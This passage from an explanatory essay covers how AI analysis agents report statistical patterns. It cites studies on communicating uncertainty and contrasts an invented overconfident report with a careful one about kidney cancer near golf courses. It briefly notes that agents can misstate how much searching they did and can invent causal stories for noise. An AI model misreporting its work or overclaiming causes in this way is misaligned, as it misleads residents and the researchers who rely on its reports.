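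Words are also easier to misunderstand than numbers. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what the IPCC's terms, such as "very likely", meant. Their interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

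AI systems can influence readers in the same way. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in some conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with the system less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal phrasing, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

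These experiments support giving numbers, and they suggest that people can make use of uncertainty when it is stated honestly. But they used short statements, and none dealt with a suspected cancer cluster, so they don't show how someone would respond to a page of caveats about a possible cluster on their own street.

### What an AI system should report

The following list is a proposal. It applies the agencies' advice to the problems that researchers have found in AI analysts. A report of a pattern should include:

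- **The number of tests.** The software's log should supply it, because an agent's own account of its search can be wrong.
- **The number of findings that chance would produce.** This is the AI counterpart of the expected number of cases.
- **The size of the effect, with an interval.**
- **The main rival explanations**, especially confounding and differences in how closely doctors look for disease.
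- **Whether anyone has tested the pattern on held-out data.**
- **The next test**, with a statement of what result would count against the pattern.

Suppose that an agent searches a state's cancer records and finds more kidney cancer near golf courses. The finding is invented, and so are both reports. A bad one might read:

> People who live near a golf course are twice as likely to develop kidney cancer (p = 0.0015). This highly significant result probably reflects long-term exposure to the pesticides used on the grass, which the kidneys filter from the blood. Residents may wish to have their water tested.

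The ratio and the p-value are correct. The explanation sounds reasonable, but the agent had no data on pesticides, and Kucharski's agent offered similar explanations for patterns in random noise. A better report of the same finding might read:

> This is a lead to check, and it may well be chance. From 2016 to 2020, people living within half a mile of a golf course had 24 kidney cancers, when 12 would be expected from state rates for their age and sex (ratio 2.0, 95% interval 1.3 to 2.9). This was the strongest of 600 links tested, between 60 neighbourhood features and 10 cancers. If none of the links were real, about one would be this strong and about 30 would have a p-value below 0.05; 34 did. Even if the excess is real, golf courses may not be the cause. People who live near them tend to be wealthier and may have more medical scans, which often reveal kidney tumours by accident. The records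 don't cover income, scans, smoking or pesticides. Nobody has yet tested the link on other data. The next step is to count kidney cancers in the same areas from 2021 to 2025, when 12 would again be expected. A count of 19 or more would support the link. The chance of reaching 19 is 87% if the risk is really doubled, but about one in three if the risk is only 40% higher, so a lower count would not rule out a small effect.

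The second report is about four times as long, but a reader who stops after the first sentence still learns the most important thing. The comparison between 34 findings and 30 expected ones also helps the reader judge the whole list, since chance could account for nearly all of it. If the search had produced 200 findings instead, the same comparison would be a reason to take the list more seriously.

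### Whether the detail helps

Many people will not read four paragraphs about a correlation, and some will remember only "twice as likely" and "golf course". If every report carries the same warning, readers will learn to skip it, as they skip the warnings on medicine packets. A system that always writes "this may be chance" would be nearly as uninformative as one that never does. The first sentence of a report should therefore depend on the evidence, and should be different for a pattern that has passed a test on new data than for one that has not.

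Detail can also alarm people. Homeowners beside a golf course may worry about 24 cancers even if the report explains the number carefully, and a prospective buyer may not read the explanation. Foster and colleagues advise agencies to plan how they will inform communities when a pattern is unusual and needs further assessment. An agency that follows this advice would not have to announce every high rate found in routine monitoring. An AI system could likewise give researchers the full list of patterns and leave any public announcement until someone has tested the finding on new data.

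Staying silent can also do harm, especially when people already know about the pattern. Keyport's residents had their own count before the state said anything about it, and an agency that waited for certainty would have left them with nothing to compare it with. In that situation, a rough expected number, with an explanation of how rough it is, is more useful than a promise to investigate.

Reports also need updating. Ladera Health Watch has promised to publish the registry's results "whatever they show", and agencies that follow the guidelines keep in touch with the person who first called. An AI agent usually finishes its session and keeps no record of who read its findings, so the company or research group that runs it has to follow up. If the golf-course areas turn out to have 14 kidney cancers from 2021 to 2025, that figure belongs at the top of the original report, where people who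 look up the earlier count of 24 will see it.
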